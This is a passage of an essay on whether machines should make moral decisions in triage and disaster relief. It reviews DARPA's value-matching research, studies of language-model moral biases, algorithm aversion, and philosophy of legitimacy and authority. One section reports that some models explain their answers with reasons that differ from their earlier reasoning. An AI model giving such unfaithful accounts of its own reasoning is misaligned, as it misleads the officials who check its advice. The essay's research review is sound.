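Measuring fairness as well helps, but small differences in the medic's scores can change the decision. Suppose the model rates treating everyone together 0.9 on fairness and the split 0.3, and the medic scores 1 on fairness. If the formula uses straight-line distance, the two plans tie when her risk aversion is 0.9. At 0.95 the machine leaves three patients to the assistant, and at 0.85 it treats all six together. It's doubtful that any questionnaire can measure a person so finely. The formula also adds another hidden weight by assuming that both attributes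 matter equally. Kitware has since added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to a case.

The best model that Hu and colleagues tested, when given instructions and sampled repeatedly, chose the option with the requested label 83 percent of the time for high targets and 86 percent for low ones. Without instructions, it did so about 50 percent of the time. But only eight scenarios tested risk aversion. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found "frequent alignment errors" in the dataset, so they revised it and expanded it to 200 scenarios.

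A model can score highly on this test while making bad decisions. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper behind Kitware's method, defines the correct choice as the option closest to the target, whatever the target is. Hu and colleagues' instruction to the model for a low-fairness target includes the words "reasoning should reflect your prejudices", and a model that follows it gets full marks.

### Did medics trust the matched machines?

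The programme measures its own success by trust, which *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the machine. Kitware claims that its matched systems earned higher trust ratings than baseline systems in Phase 1, which dealt with medical triage. Its summary doesn't give the size of the difference, and Kitware has an interest in the result because it announced an $11.5 million contract for the work (2023).

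*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants answered questions that measured their attributes and then saw decisions from a matched AI, a baseline AI and a mismatched AI. They trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Participants whom the researchers call "delegators" chose the matched AI over the baseline in 85 percent of forced choices. CACI, the contractor that leads the evaluation team, doesn't build the systems, but researchers from Kitware and another contractor, RTX BBN, co-wrote the paper, so the evaluation isn't fully independent.

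The target for Phase 2 is also 85 percent, but Kitware describes that target in two different ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as raising people's preference for matched systems over baseline systems from 60 to 85 percent, while *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount. These goals are very different, because a medic who prefers a matched system to a baseline one may still refuse to leave a casualty to either. The result from McVay and colleagues is relevant to the first goal but tells us little about the second.

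Other research points the same way but doesn't settle how much people would delegate. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), also funded by DARPA, tested 263 civilians with no medical training. It used a simpler alignment score: 1 if a simulated decision-maker made the same choice as the participant and 0 if it didn't. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched, but participants only rated their trust and didn't have to delegate a decision. In October 2025, British military medics in a trial chose whether to delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. The British defence laboratory Dstl described the trial in a March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which doesn't include results.

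According to the trade site HSToday, DARPA originally planned to use Phase 2 to study triage after mass-casualty events, which would have brought the work closer to disaster relief. Kitware reports that the phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity, where decisions involve trade-offs between the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

Even if the method succeeds, a trusted person may have dispositions that a public body shouldn't copy. McVay and colleagues measured "affiliation focus", the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit, and "merit focus", the tendency to favour patients who weren't to blame for the situation. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A machine that copied a medic with a strong affiliation focus would break that rule, and medics with the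 same loyalty might trust it more for that. DARPA recognises that trust can be misplaced, and its *When should machines decide?* (2024) gives the aim as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so".

Shared values also aren't enough to justify delegation. A system that shares all the coordinator's priorities but doesn't know about the contaminated well will still send the truck to the wrong place. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should weigh how well the machine's values match her own against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. On this analysis, trusting a machine with every problem that might arise requires a near-perfect match in values and complete trust in its beliefs.

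### Relying on a language model's own judgement

The easiest method is to describe the case to a general-purpose language model and ask what to do, because nobody has to run a survey, measure an expert or choose a weight. Companies train these models on large amounts of text and then fine-tune them to give answers that people find helpful and acceptable. An agency that asks a model for a moral judgement adopts whatever values this training produces.

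Those values can lean strongly one way. With no added reasoning method, GPT-4 chose the option labelled "high" in 85.5 percent of Chen and colleagues' triage tests. GPT-4o matched high targets 88 percent of the time and low targets only 22 percent. When Chen and colleagues had the model list the relevant facts, weight them and score each option before choosing, its match with low targets rose to 68 percent, still well below the 90.5 percent for high ones. An agency that wanted a less rule-bound or less utilitarian assistant might therefore find it hard to get one.

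The wording of a question can also affect a model's decision. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing. A second study with 474 people found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A model with this bias could answer "no" both when asked whether the coordinator should send the truck to the village and when asked whether she should keep it away. The researchers compared models before and after fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning for use as chatbots probably caused both biases.

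Language also matters. Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, and found that agreement with human preferences varied significantly between languages. A relief agency whose staff work in two languages could get different advice about the same flood.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 models and found that proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were, on average, relatively close to human preferences. But newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones, and many models gave some principles much more emphasis than people did. An agency that relies on a model could therefore get different advice after the supplier updates it.

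Agreement with ethicists is harder to measure, since ethicists disagree with one another. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare GPT-4o's advice with answers from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that the advice was persuasive, but readers may simply have preferred its style. The dilemmas were also personal, and people can ignore bad advice about a family quarrel much more easily than they can avoid the effects of a bad public decision.

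The reasons a model gives may not help an official check its advice. Samway and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, put more than 600 trolley problems to language models. The models' reasoning before an answer tended to appeal to duties, while their explanations afterwards shifted towards good results. An official who reads only the later explanation could think the model had weighed the number of lives at stake when its earlier reasoning had relied mostly on a rule.

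Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and newer ones may be more consistent. An agency would need to test the model it plans to use, in the languages the agency uses, with each question phrased in several ways. Such a test can reveal inconsistency, but a model that answers consistently may still be wrong.

### Copying intuition or correcting it

Copying human judgement can remove some of its errors, as Kleinberg's imitation of the bail judges showed, but not an error that everyone shares. If all the coordinators in an agency favour whichever place phones most often, a machine that learns from their decisions will do the same on every shift.

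A machine matched to a person also gives that person a poor second opinion. If engineers set a planning system to share the coordinator's attributes, it will probably send the truck to the village too. The agreement may reassure her, but it is no evidence that she is right, because the engineers built it in.

A machine that departs from human intuition could correct errors in that intuition, but its designers then need another standard for what counts as correct. They might follow Singer and have the machine save as many lives as possible, but someone who would give more weight to people who have waited longest can ask why saving the most lives should take priority.

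In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad apply this problem to AI. They examine arguments that cast doubt on our values because they evolved, and conclude that these arguments challenge the idea of aligning AI with values. If evolution has made people care too much about whoever is nearby, a machine that matches their values will make the same mistake. But designers who throw out every value that evolution shaped may have no values left to build in. Berker made a similar point about the preference for saving five people over one.

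An agency can make some progress without solving this by using people's firmer judgements to correct their less firm ones. Once the coordinators have agreed to disregard phone calls, for example, engineers can remove call volume from the data before training a model on past decisions, and check that nothing else in the data stands in for it. This won't settle the value of k, because people still disagree about that after thinking carefully.

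Designers can also prevent a machine from making a particular judgement. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes the Aerial Remote Triage System, which ranks casualties from the air by signs such as heavy bleeding, walking and consciousness. Its designers thought it unethical to remotely classify someone as dead, so they created a "violet" category for such cases. The system still ranks the other casualties by priorities its designers chose before any supervisor saw a patient.

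## Why do people object to machines making moral decisions?

Even if the agency finds weights that all its coordinators accept, and the planning system applies them correctly, some people in the town and the village may still object to a machine choosing between them. Psychologists have tried to find out why, mostly by asking online volunteers about imaginary cases. Their experiments are better evidence of what people say they would accept than of how people act in a real flood.

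### Evidence of an aversion

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on who should make decisions about life, death and liberty. In each of the five below, about 240 people in the United States and Canada read about a decision. Half were told that a machine made it, and half that a human did. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that machine or human to make the decision. The last column gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium effect.

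| Decision | Machine | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

The machine scored below the midpoint of 3 every time, even when the child recovered. But the doctor whose patient died also scored below 3, and the officer whose missile killed children scored just below it. Some of the discomfort was therefore with the decision or its result, regardless of whether a person or a machine decided.

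Bigman and Gray attributed the rest to beliefs about minds. In the parole study, people rated the computer's ability to think and plan at 2.73 out of 5, against 3.88 for the human committee, and its capacity for feelings such as fear and compassion at 1.20, against 3.70. A statistical analysis linked both ratings to how acceptable people found each decision-maker. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate the computer poorly on everything. The description of parole also mentioned prisoners' remorse and victims' emotional testimony, which may have made feelings seem especially relevant.

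A more direct test was inconclusive. Another 240 people listened to a medical computer that either spoke flatly and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. People attributed more feeling to the expressive computer but didn't find it significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may seem eerie, which would cancel out the benefit.

People also lose confidence in machines that make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named for people's tendency to choose human forecasters over more accurate algorithms. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Before the main task, some saw how 15 predictions by themselves, a statistical model or both compared with the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions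 or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Across the five studies, the model was more accurate than people, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human. They also forgave a human more readily than the model for the same mistake.

### When people prefer algorithms

Other researchers have cited that work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the participants who hadn't seen any predictions chose the model more often than the human.

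In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice but told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured how far the advice moved each person's estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the coordinator guesses that 100 people are sheltering in a school, hears an estimate of 200 and revises her guess to 145, she has given the estimate a weight of 0.45. That was the average when 202 people guessed how heavy someone was from a photograph and thought an algorithm had advised them. When they thought the advice came from other people, the average was 0.30, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked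 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. A coordinator is in both positions, since she is experienced and has to choose between the machine's judgement and her own.

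### What makes the difference

Some of the contrast comes from who has the final say. Logg and colleagues' participants could ignore the advice they received, while Bigman and Gray's machines made the decision. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice. The kind of question also matters. Whether one stranger will like another is subjective, but answering only requires a prediction, while deciding whether to risk a child's life to prevent paralysis also requires a judgement about which risks are worth taking.

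People's preference for the doctor over the computer can reverse when they see that the computer performs better. When Bigman and Gray gave both the same 75 percent success rate, 7 percent of people chose the computer. When they raised the computer's rate to 95 percent, 72 percent did. But when people rated only one of the two, a higher success rate made no clear difference to the rating of either the computer or the doctor, so this result reflects how people use statistics more than how they see machines.

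A cautious machine may seem to make many mistakes. At the 10 percent threshold in the earlier flood example, as many as nine in ten evacuations could turn out to be unnecessary. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found a similar problem when they simulated a robot that advises a person searching buildings for threats. The person can save time by going straight in, or stay safe by sending an armoured machine first. Even when the robot and the person both gave safety a very high weight, trust was generally low, because the simulated person judged advice by its outcome and most precautions looked like wasted time. The researchers built the simulated person to judge that way, so the result depends on an assumption about real people that the simulation could not test.

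People may also suspect a machine of having the wrong values. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*) found that people expect such advisers to be more utilitarian than humans, and distrust advisers who are. Villagers who hear that a computer ranked the town first may assume that it only counted people, even if its formula gives long waits heavy weight. Bhat and colleagues' simulations suggest that a difference in values reduces trust only slightly when danger is rare but much more when it is common, as it is in disaster relief.

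### Enforcing a rule or making one

People seem more willing to let a machine enforce a moral rule than decide what the rule should be. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) had people read about companies that had appointed either an AI or an executive to check that they met ethical standards, when breaking them would be profitable. In one study of 259 people, those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the company's shoes (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). In another, 299 people rated a bank's checks, and the AI scored higher by a wider margin (5.24 against 4.21). They also thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives.

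Nyilasy and colleagues believe that this difference in perceived motives explains the preference, but their planned test did not support this. They told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. This should have removed the AI's advantage, but the advantage stayed at about 0.3 points. The final study, with 302 people, compared the two roles directly on a scale from 0 (a human would act more ethically) to 100 (an AI would). People were roughly evenly divided about enforcing existing rules (average 46.9) and favoured the human for deciding what the rules should be (average 34.5).

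A relief agency could use this distinction. A program that checks whether drivers delivered all the water they signed for is enforcing a rule, and people might well prefer it to a manager whose cousin owns the trucks. Choosing k, which sets how steeply suffering rises with the wait, means making a rule. But the two roles are easy to confuse. The Sphere Handbook's principle that aid should follow need gives no way to weigh a long wait against a large number of people, so a program can't simply enforce it. An agency that described its planning system as just applying the handbook would be presenting a moral decision as routine checking.

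### Advising, drafting and acting

People can agree with a machine's conclusion without agreeing with its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, you must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If you care more about other people than about achievement, one adviser says to go to the party because your presence shows that you care. A second gives the same advice, but because going will strengthen your reputation. A third appeals to your concern for your friend but tells you to stay at home, since overextending yourself is bad for a friendship.

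Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite conclusion (40 percent), followed by the one that shared both their values and their conclusion (31 percent) and the one that shared only their conclusion (29 percent). They may have wanted a challenge they could take seriously. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred conclusion from a questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was supposed to oppose them.

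This preference disappeared when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants. They refused all three advisers in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult, 27 percent of choices about letting one draft a message, and 38 percent of choices about letting one act for them. The drafting tasks involved different situations, so the drafting figure is less comparable with the other two. Participants were about as likely to refuse to let an adviser act on personal matters as on decisions that affected others.

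If this carries over to public decisions, the coordinator may find a system's advice most useful when it takes her concern for fairness seriously and still favors the town. Even then, she might refuse to let the system dispatch the truck.

### What surveys find

The public's view of AI varies widely with its use. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 589 Americans rate 100 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with each person rating 12. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated lowest, at 1.31. The proportions of people who thought a use risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability explained 91 percent of the variation in average ratings between uses. Some of this may come from people judging a use first and then choosing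 faults to match. A stricter analysis that corrected for this explained 47 percent.

Accountability mattered for organisations' uses of AI but had no clear effect on personal ones. Other things being equal, an organisational use that everyone thought reduced accountability would score about one point lower than one that nobody thought did. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Arnesen and colleagues, which found that people were more favourable to public-sector AI in welfare-to-work programmes and refugee settlement than in parole decisions.

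### What the aversion proves

Researchers and officials can treat the aversion to machines making moral decisions as a bias to overcome, as evidence that those decisions lack something valuable, or as a practical obstacle. In a hypothetical county, a forecasting system gives timely warning of 90 percent of floods, while officials give timely warning of 70 percent. Residents of a riverside district still say they don't want a machine to order them out of their homes.

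The aversion looks most like a bias if residents stopped trusting the system after one false alarm but would have forgiven an official for the same mistake. The county could then show them both records, and many would probably change their minds, as people did when they saw the doctor's and the computer's success rates together. But residents who have never seen the records aren't biased merely because they doubt an unfamiliar machine. Preferring the human also doesn't reduce accuracy when the two perform equally well. It is harder to explain why 28 percent of people still chose the doctor when the computer's success rate was 20 percentage points higher. They may have disbelieved the figures or thought a human decision was worth the extra risk to the child, but the experiment can't show which.

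A resident may instead worry that nobody will answer for a wrong order, or that the system doesn't know her neighbour can't climb stairs. Both are good objections, and the county should be able to resolve them by naming a responsible official and adding the neighbour to its records. She may still object that a machine can't understand what it means to leave a home. That objection seems weaker for a flood forecast than for parole, where a prisoner may reasonably want someone to take his remorse seriously. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many people think a moral decision-maker needs feelings, but they don't show that it does, and an official with feelings can still be callous. The county should still investigate such objections, since discomfort with unfair relief plans once led planners to correct their formula.

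Distrust of a machine can lead to deaths if people disobey its orders. Suppose that a system orders evacuation before 90 percent of floods and officials do so before 70 percent, but 60 percent of residents would obey the system and 80 percent would obey an official. On average, the system would get 54 percent of people out before a flood (0.9 × 0.6), and the officials would get 56 percent out (0.7 × 0.8). If an official issued the orders using the system's forecasts, and residents still obeyed her as readily, 72 percent would get out (0.9 × 0.8). This is a strong reason to keep a person in charge of evacuation orders for now, but it assumes that people would obey a machine less often. People who call a machine's decision unacceptable in a survey might still follow its order to leave before a flood.

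Whether people obey a decision-maker also doesn't determine who ought to decide. If residents ignored evacuation orders from women, the county might send a man to knock on doors tonight, but it wouldn't conclude that only men should give orders. The practical argument also depends on people being able to refuse. An evacuation needs their cooperation, but thirsty families will take water no matter who chose the truck's route. An agency that cared only about obedience would therefore let machines make the decisions about people who can't refuse, and those people have at least as much reason to want a say.

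### Why trust is a poor target

An agency can raise trust in a system without making it better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A coordinator who can move the truck's departure by ten minutes may accept the rest of the plan more readily, even if it sends the truck to the wrong place. In a study with human participants, Bhat and colleagues found that a robot could gain trust by learning each user's priorities during the task, at least when it started with a poor estimate of them. A planning system that did the same would please each coordinator, even one whose priorities were unfair to the villages.

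More trust does harm when the system is wrong. Suppose it directs 1,000 residents along the hill road because its map doesn't show that a bridge is down. If a publicity campaign has raised obedience from 60 to 80 percent, another 200 people will drive towards the fallen bridge. The campaign would still be a success by a measure such as DARPA's, which tracks people's willingness to delegate.

The county would do better to help residents judge when the system deserves their trust. It could publish all of the system's forecasts alongside the officials' forecasts, including false alarms and missed floods. It could also explain in advance how many false alarms to expect from a cautious threshold. Some residents might trust the system less after reading this, and they could be right to. Where floods are rare, residents will have good reason to stay doubtful for a long time.

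## How can a machine's decision be justified to those it affects?

If the truck goes to the town first, somebody in the village will ask why her family should go fifty hours without water, and who had the right to decide that. Publishing the system's flood forecasts won't answer her, because she isn't disputing them.

Philosophers call the right to decide for others legitimacy, and a decision-maker can be correct without having it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) defines legitimacy as a relation between the people who wield power through an automated system and the people they wield it over. An elected council might therefore legitimately use planning software to decide where to send a truck, while a militia that had seized the truck's depot could not, even if both sent it to the same place.

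### Four kinds of justification

An official who has to answer the village can appeal to a good expected outcome. With k at 0.05, sending the truck to the town first has the lower deprivation cost. Compared with going to the village first, it makes the 60 villagers wait four hours longer and 300 townspeople wait twelve hours less, a net saving of 3,360 person-hours. This is a strong case, but most of the benefit goes to other people, and the villagers may reject that value of k.

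She can also offer reasons that the villagers could accept even if they dislike the result. A fair-minded person could accept "We count everyone's thirst equally" even when the decision goes against them, but not "The mayor is a friend of the minister" or "The townspeople phoned more often". *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* takes a similar approach to risk tools such as COMPAS and to software that rates schoolteachers.

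Fair-minded people can still disagree about k. A villager can reasonably say that the hours between 46 and 50 are dangerous while those between 12 and 24 are only miserable, and a townsperson can reasonably reply that twelve hours for 300 people matter more than four hours for 60.

When acceptable reasons leave a choice open, a fair procedure can settle it. The agency might be able to show that people with the authority to choose k did so before the flood, after hearing from residents of the hills and the plain, and that it applied the same figure to both places. If an engineer set k to 0.05 because the test results looked sensible, the agency has no such procedure to point to, even if the number is a good one.

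Finally, the official can offer contestability, which means that affected people can, in practice, challenge a decision and have it changed. An appeal that takes six weeks can change k before the next flood, but it comes too late to get anyone water during this one. To help the villagers now, someone who can redirect the truck has to answer the phone within minutes.

An official could say something like this to the village, provided every sentence was true:

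> "The truck is going to the town first. It should reach you in about ten hours, and by then you will have had no water for fifty hours. If we had sent it to you first, you would have had water four hours sooner, and 300 people in the town would have waited twelve hours longer. We count every person the same, and we count each hour without water as worse than the one before. The relief board, not the computer, decided how much worse when it set a figure last spring. That was a judgement, and with a higher figure you would have come first. We have you down as 60 people. If you tell me now that there are more than 200 of you, or that anyone is seriously ill, I can still change the order. If you think the board's figure is wrong, someone from the village can speak at its meeting in June."

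She couldn't truthfully say that the computer decided, because people chose the figure that put the town first. She also couldn't say that no fairer plan existed, since going to the village first would have shortened the longest wait. If no board had discussed k, she would have to leave out the sentences about the board, and the villagers would have good reason to complain.

### Should the better decision-maker decide?

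A simpler argument is that if the machine makes better decisions than people do, perhaps people should follow it, and its record is all the justification an official needs to give. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of authority that could support this argument, though he had governments and laws in mind. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's.

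*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's ideas to AI in government and begins by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, as a flood forecast does. A practical authority gives them reasons to act, as an evacuation order does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the three parts of Raz's account of practical authority. A directive should rest on reasons that its recipient already has. It binds her if she is likely to act better on those reasons by accepting it than by judging for herself. Once it binds her, it replaces those reasons in her thinking, so she shouldn't weigh them against it again.

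Suppose that 70 of every 100 trucks get through when the coordinator picks the roads, and 85 do when she follows the system. She already wants the trucks to get through, so she has a reason to follow it. If she treats the heavy rain as another reason to avoid the hill road, she counts it twice, because the system has already accounted for it. If she overrides the system whenever she feels strongly, she may lose much of the benefit, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. Raz would still let her override it in clear cases, such as when a driver radios that a bridge is down.

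On this account, a system can have authority over some people and subjects but not others. It might bind a tired generalist but not a dispatcher who knows the roads better. It might also bind the coordinator on roads but not on k, because no record of correct moral answers shows that she would do better by adopting 0.05. Even on roads, she may not know whether the system deserves her obedience. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority deserves obedience. Hardly anyone could form such beliefs about the system in a county with one serious flood in a decade.

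Raz also accepted that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he does, but he should still choose his own. People in a district may feel the same about how they share water.

His account fits an evacuation order better than it fits the truck's route. A resident who obeys the order acts on her own reason to stay alive, but the villagers have to wait for the sake of people in the town. Their main reason to accept the plan is its fairness, which they dispute.

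Critics also doubt that giving good directions is enough for authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following all her instructions. If the client ignores her, he may be foolish, but he hasn't wronged her, and she has no standing to demand that he obey. Raz replied that he was explaining the power to impose duties, which doesn't require a right to rule. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that his test doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

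The political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself entitle anyone to power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know best, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. He disqualifies views that are crazy or vicious, such as a belief in racial supremacy, but not every mistaken view. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to a proposal to give economists more votes. Even if economists know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and he thinks that is enough to defeat the justification.

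Estlund still cares about getting the right answer. If only fairness mattered, he points out, a government could replace elections with coin flips. He uses the jury as his model. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner he privately believes to be innocent, because a proper trial has moral force even when the verdict is wrong. It has this force partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts, and people with very different views can see that they do.

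The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, accepts that a nutritionist can't force anyone to follow a diet, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. In the case of bail, this means that a judge whose overrides keep making things worse should lose the power to override, even though the tool has no right to rule. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show whether the tool or a better judge should replace her.

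*Estlund on Epistocracy* offers another reason why the best decision-maker shouldn't always decide. The available options may depend on who is deciding. If the villagers had helped choose the rule, they might offer to meet the truck halfway with their own pickups, an option no planner had entered.

Estlund seems right that accuracy alone gives nobody the authority to set k, but his argument doesn't rule out using a machine. A district could authorise its council to use one, much as a patient consents to surgery. The decision would then rest on that authorisation as well as the machine's record.

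### Acting on a verdict one doesn't understand

Suppose the machine is right that the town should come first, and the coordinator follows it without seeing why. Philosophers call the human version of this case moral deference. Sarah McGrath pointed out that it is normal to rely on someone else's word about whether it will rain. But it seems strange for someone who knows all the facts about farming to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so. McGrath considered this a puzzle for anyone who thinks there are moral truths that some people know better than others.

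Alison Hills explained the strangeness by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. A person who understands why an act is right can explain it in her own words and work out what to do when the facts change. If the coordinator merely follows the ranking, she won't know what to do when 150 people from nearby farms turn up in the village and the connection is down. She also can't tell the villagers anything except that the computer ranked them second. Hills also thought that a good person does the right thing for the right reasons, and that a person who defers doesn't do this.

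David Enoch defended deferring to a friend whose moral judgement is more reliable than one's own. If I follow my own judgement instead, I put other people at greater risk of being wronged, and I do so for the sake of my own moral achievement.

For a public official, Enoch's argument defeats Hills's argument about character, since a relief service doesn't exist to improve its coordinators. But the coordinator's job includes explaining and adapting decisions, so she loses something important even when the machine is right. She can recover some of it if the screen shows her how k affects each place. Enoch's argument also requires good evidence that the machine is the better moral judge, and no agency has that evidence about k.

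In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita doubts that a machine could be a good moral judge, because people acquire moral knowledge by living among others. He also thinks the mixture of facts and values in an overwhelmed emergency room is too complex to compute. He gives little evidence for that second claim, and machines already rank casualties crudely.

### Rule by algorithm

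If officials throughout a government defer like this, the result could be what Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, calls an "algocracy", a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. This concern differs from the familiar worry about secret data collection, because citizens might be unable to follow a government's decisions even if it published all its code.

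Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this saves room, but since unrelated products sit side by side, they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that citizens could become just as dependent in public life. He thinks they must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose.

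Danaher doubts that the obvious remedies will work. Human reviewers can't check a model that nobody can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, the public has to rely on those experts, which brings back Estlund's objection. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might deepen the dependence. He notes that strong chess players who team up with a computer can do worse because they second-guess it too often. Still, he wouldn't dismantle these systems, since they can improve results and may reduce some officials' biases.

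*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. It also suggests that algorithmic decision-makers may not be bound by those rights and obligations in the way human rulers are. But an agency still has obligations to the villagers when it uses software, so this reply doesn't help it much if the software's opacity prevents them from correcting a wrong headcount.

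A better reply, at least for the coordinator's system, is that people can check its answer without following how the system reached it. Nobody can trace a solver's search through millions of routes, but the villagers can propose their own plan and the agency can score it with the same formula, which will show that the solver missed something if their plan scores better. If it scores worse, they know their dispute is about the formula or the data. Danaher's argument has more force if the headcounts come from a neural network trained to estimate them from satellite images, because nobody can check its reasoning in the same way.

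### Being considered as a person

A villager may understand the formula perfectly and still feel that nobody has thought about her. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that this is a real wrong even when the machine reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She builds on Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to simply as moral agents. In her view, showing this respect in a high-stakes case requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision, by appreciating what it will do to the person's life and taking responsibility for it. A judge who just reads out a program's sentence hasn't done that. Susienka believes this also diminishes the judge, because people who hand over such decisions stop exercising their moral capacities. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

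The best reply is that respecting people also means caring what happens to them. If the machine's plan would save a villager's child and the coordinator's would not, the villager could reasonably give up being considered individually. Human decision-makers often fail Susienka's test too, as the bail judges probably did in their very short hearings. A coordinator can't consider each of 360 thirsty people in a few minutes, while the formula's designers may have spent months thinking about what thirst does to people.

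Susienka also objects to treating people as data points, but goes too far in saying that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who says that an operation succeeds nine times in ten has told her patient something useful, and human judges rely on generalisations too. Susienka is right, though, that statistics can miss features of a person, which is a reason to let the person point them out.

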